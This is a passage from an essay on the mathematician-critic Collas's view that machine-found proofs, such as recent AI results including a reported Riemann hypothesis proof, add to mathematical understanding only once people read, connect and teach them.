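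Collas, writing in August 2026 shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems, doesn't dispute that such results are correct or that machines are now good at producing them. But the published account of how a model found a proof has no author to invite to a seminar and ask why it went in one direction and not another. Collas thinks a proof adds nothing to what the field understands until people read it, connect it with what they know, and teach it.

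Like the illusion theory, this view gives the reader an essential part, but for a very different reason. The proof is already correct, and the reader's part is to grasp why it works, which takes effort rather than a generous reading. The nine mathematicians who shortened and extended the unit distance proof were doing this kind of work.

Collas defines "understanding" in the essay as human understanding, so no achievement by a machine could overturn the main point. Collas says in a footnote that whether a machine could have understanding of its own is "a real question and not this essay's". Observation could test one claim, that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making. Collas knows of nothing that would prevent a system from doing so, but would still want a person to recognize that the choice was good. On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models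 produced in November will add to mathematical understanding only as far as people work out what is in its 17.4 million lines.
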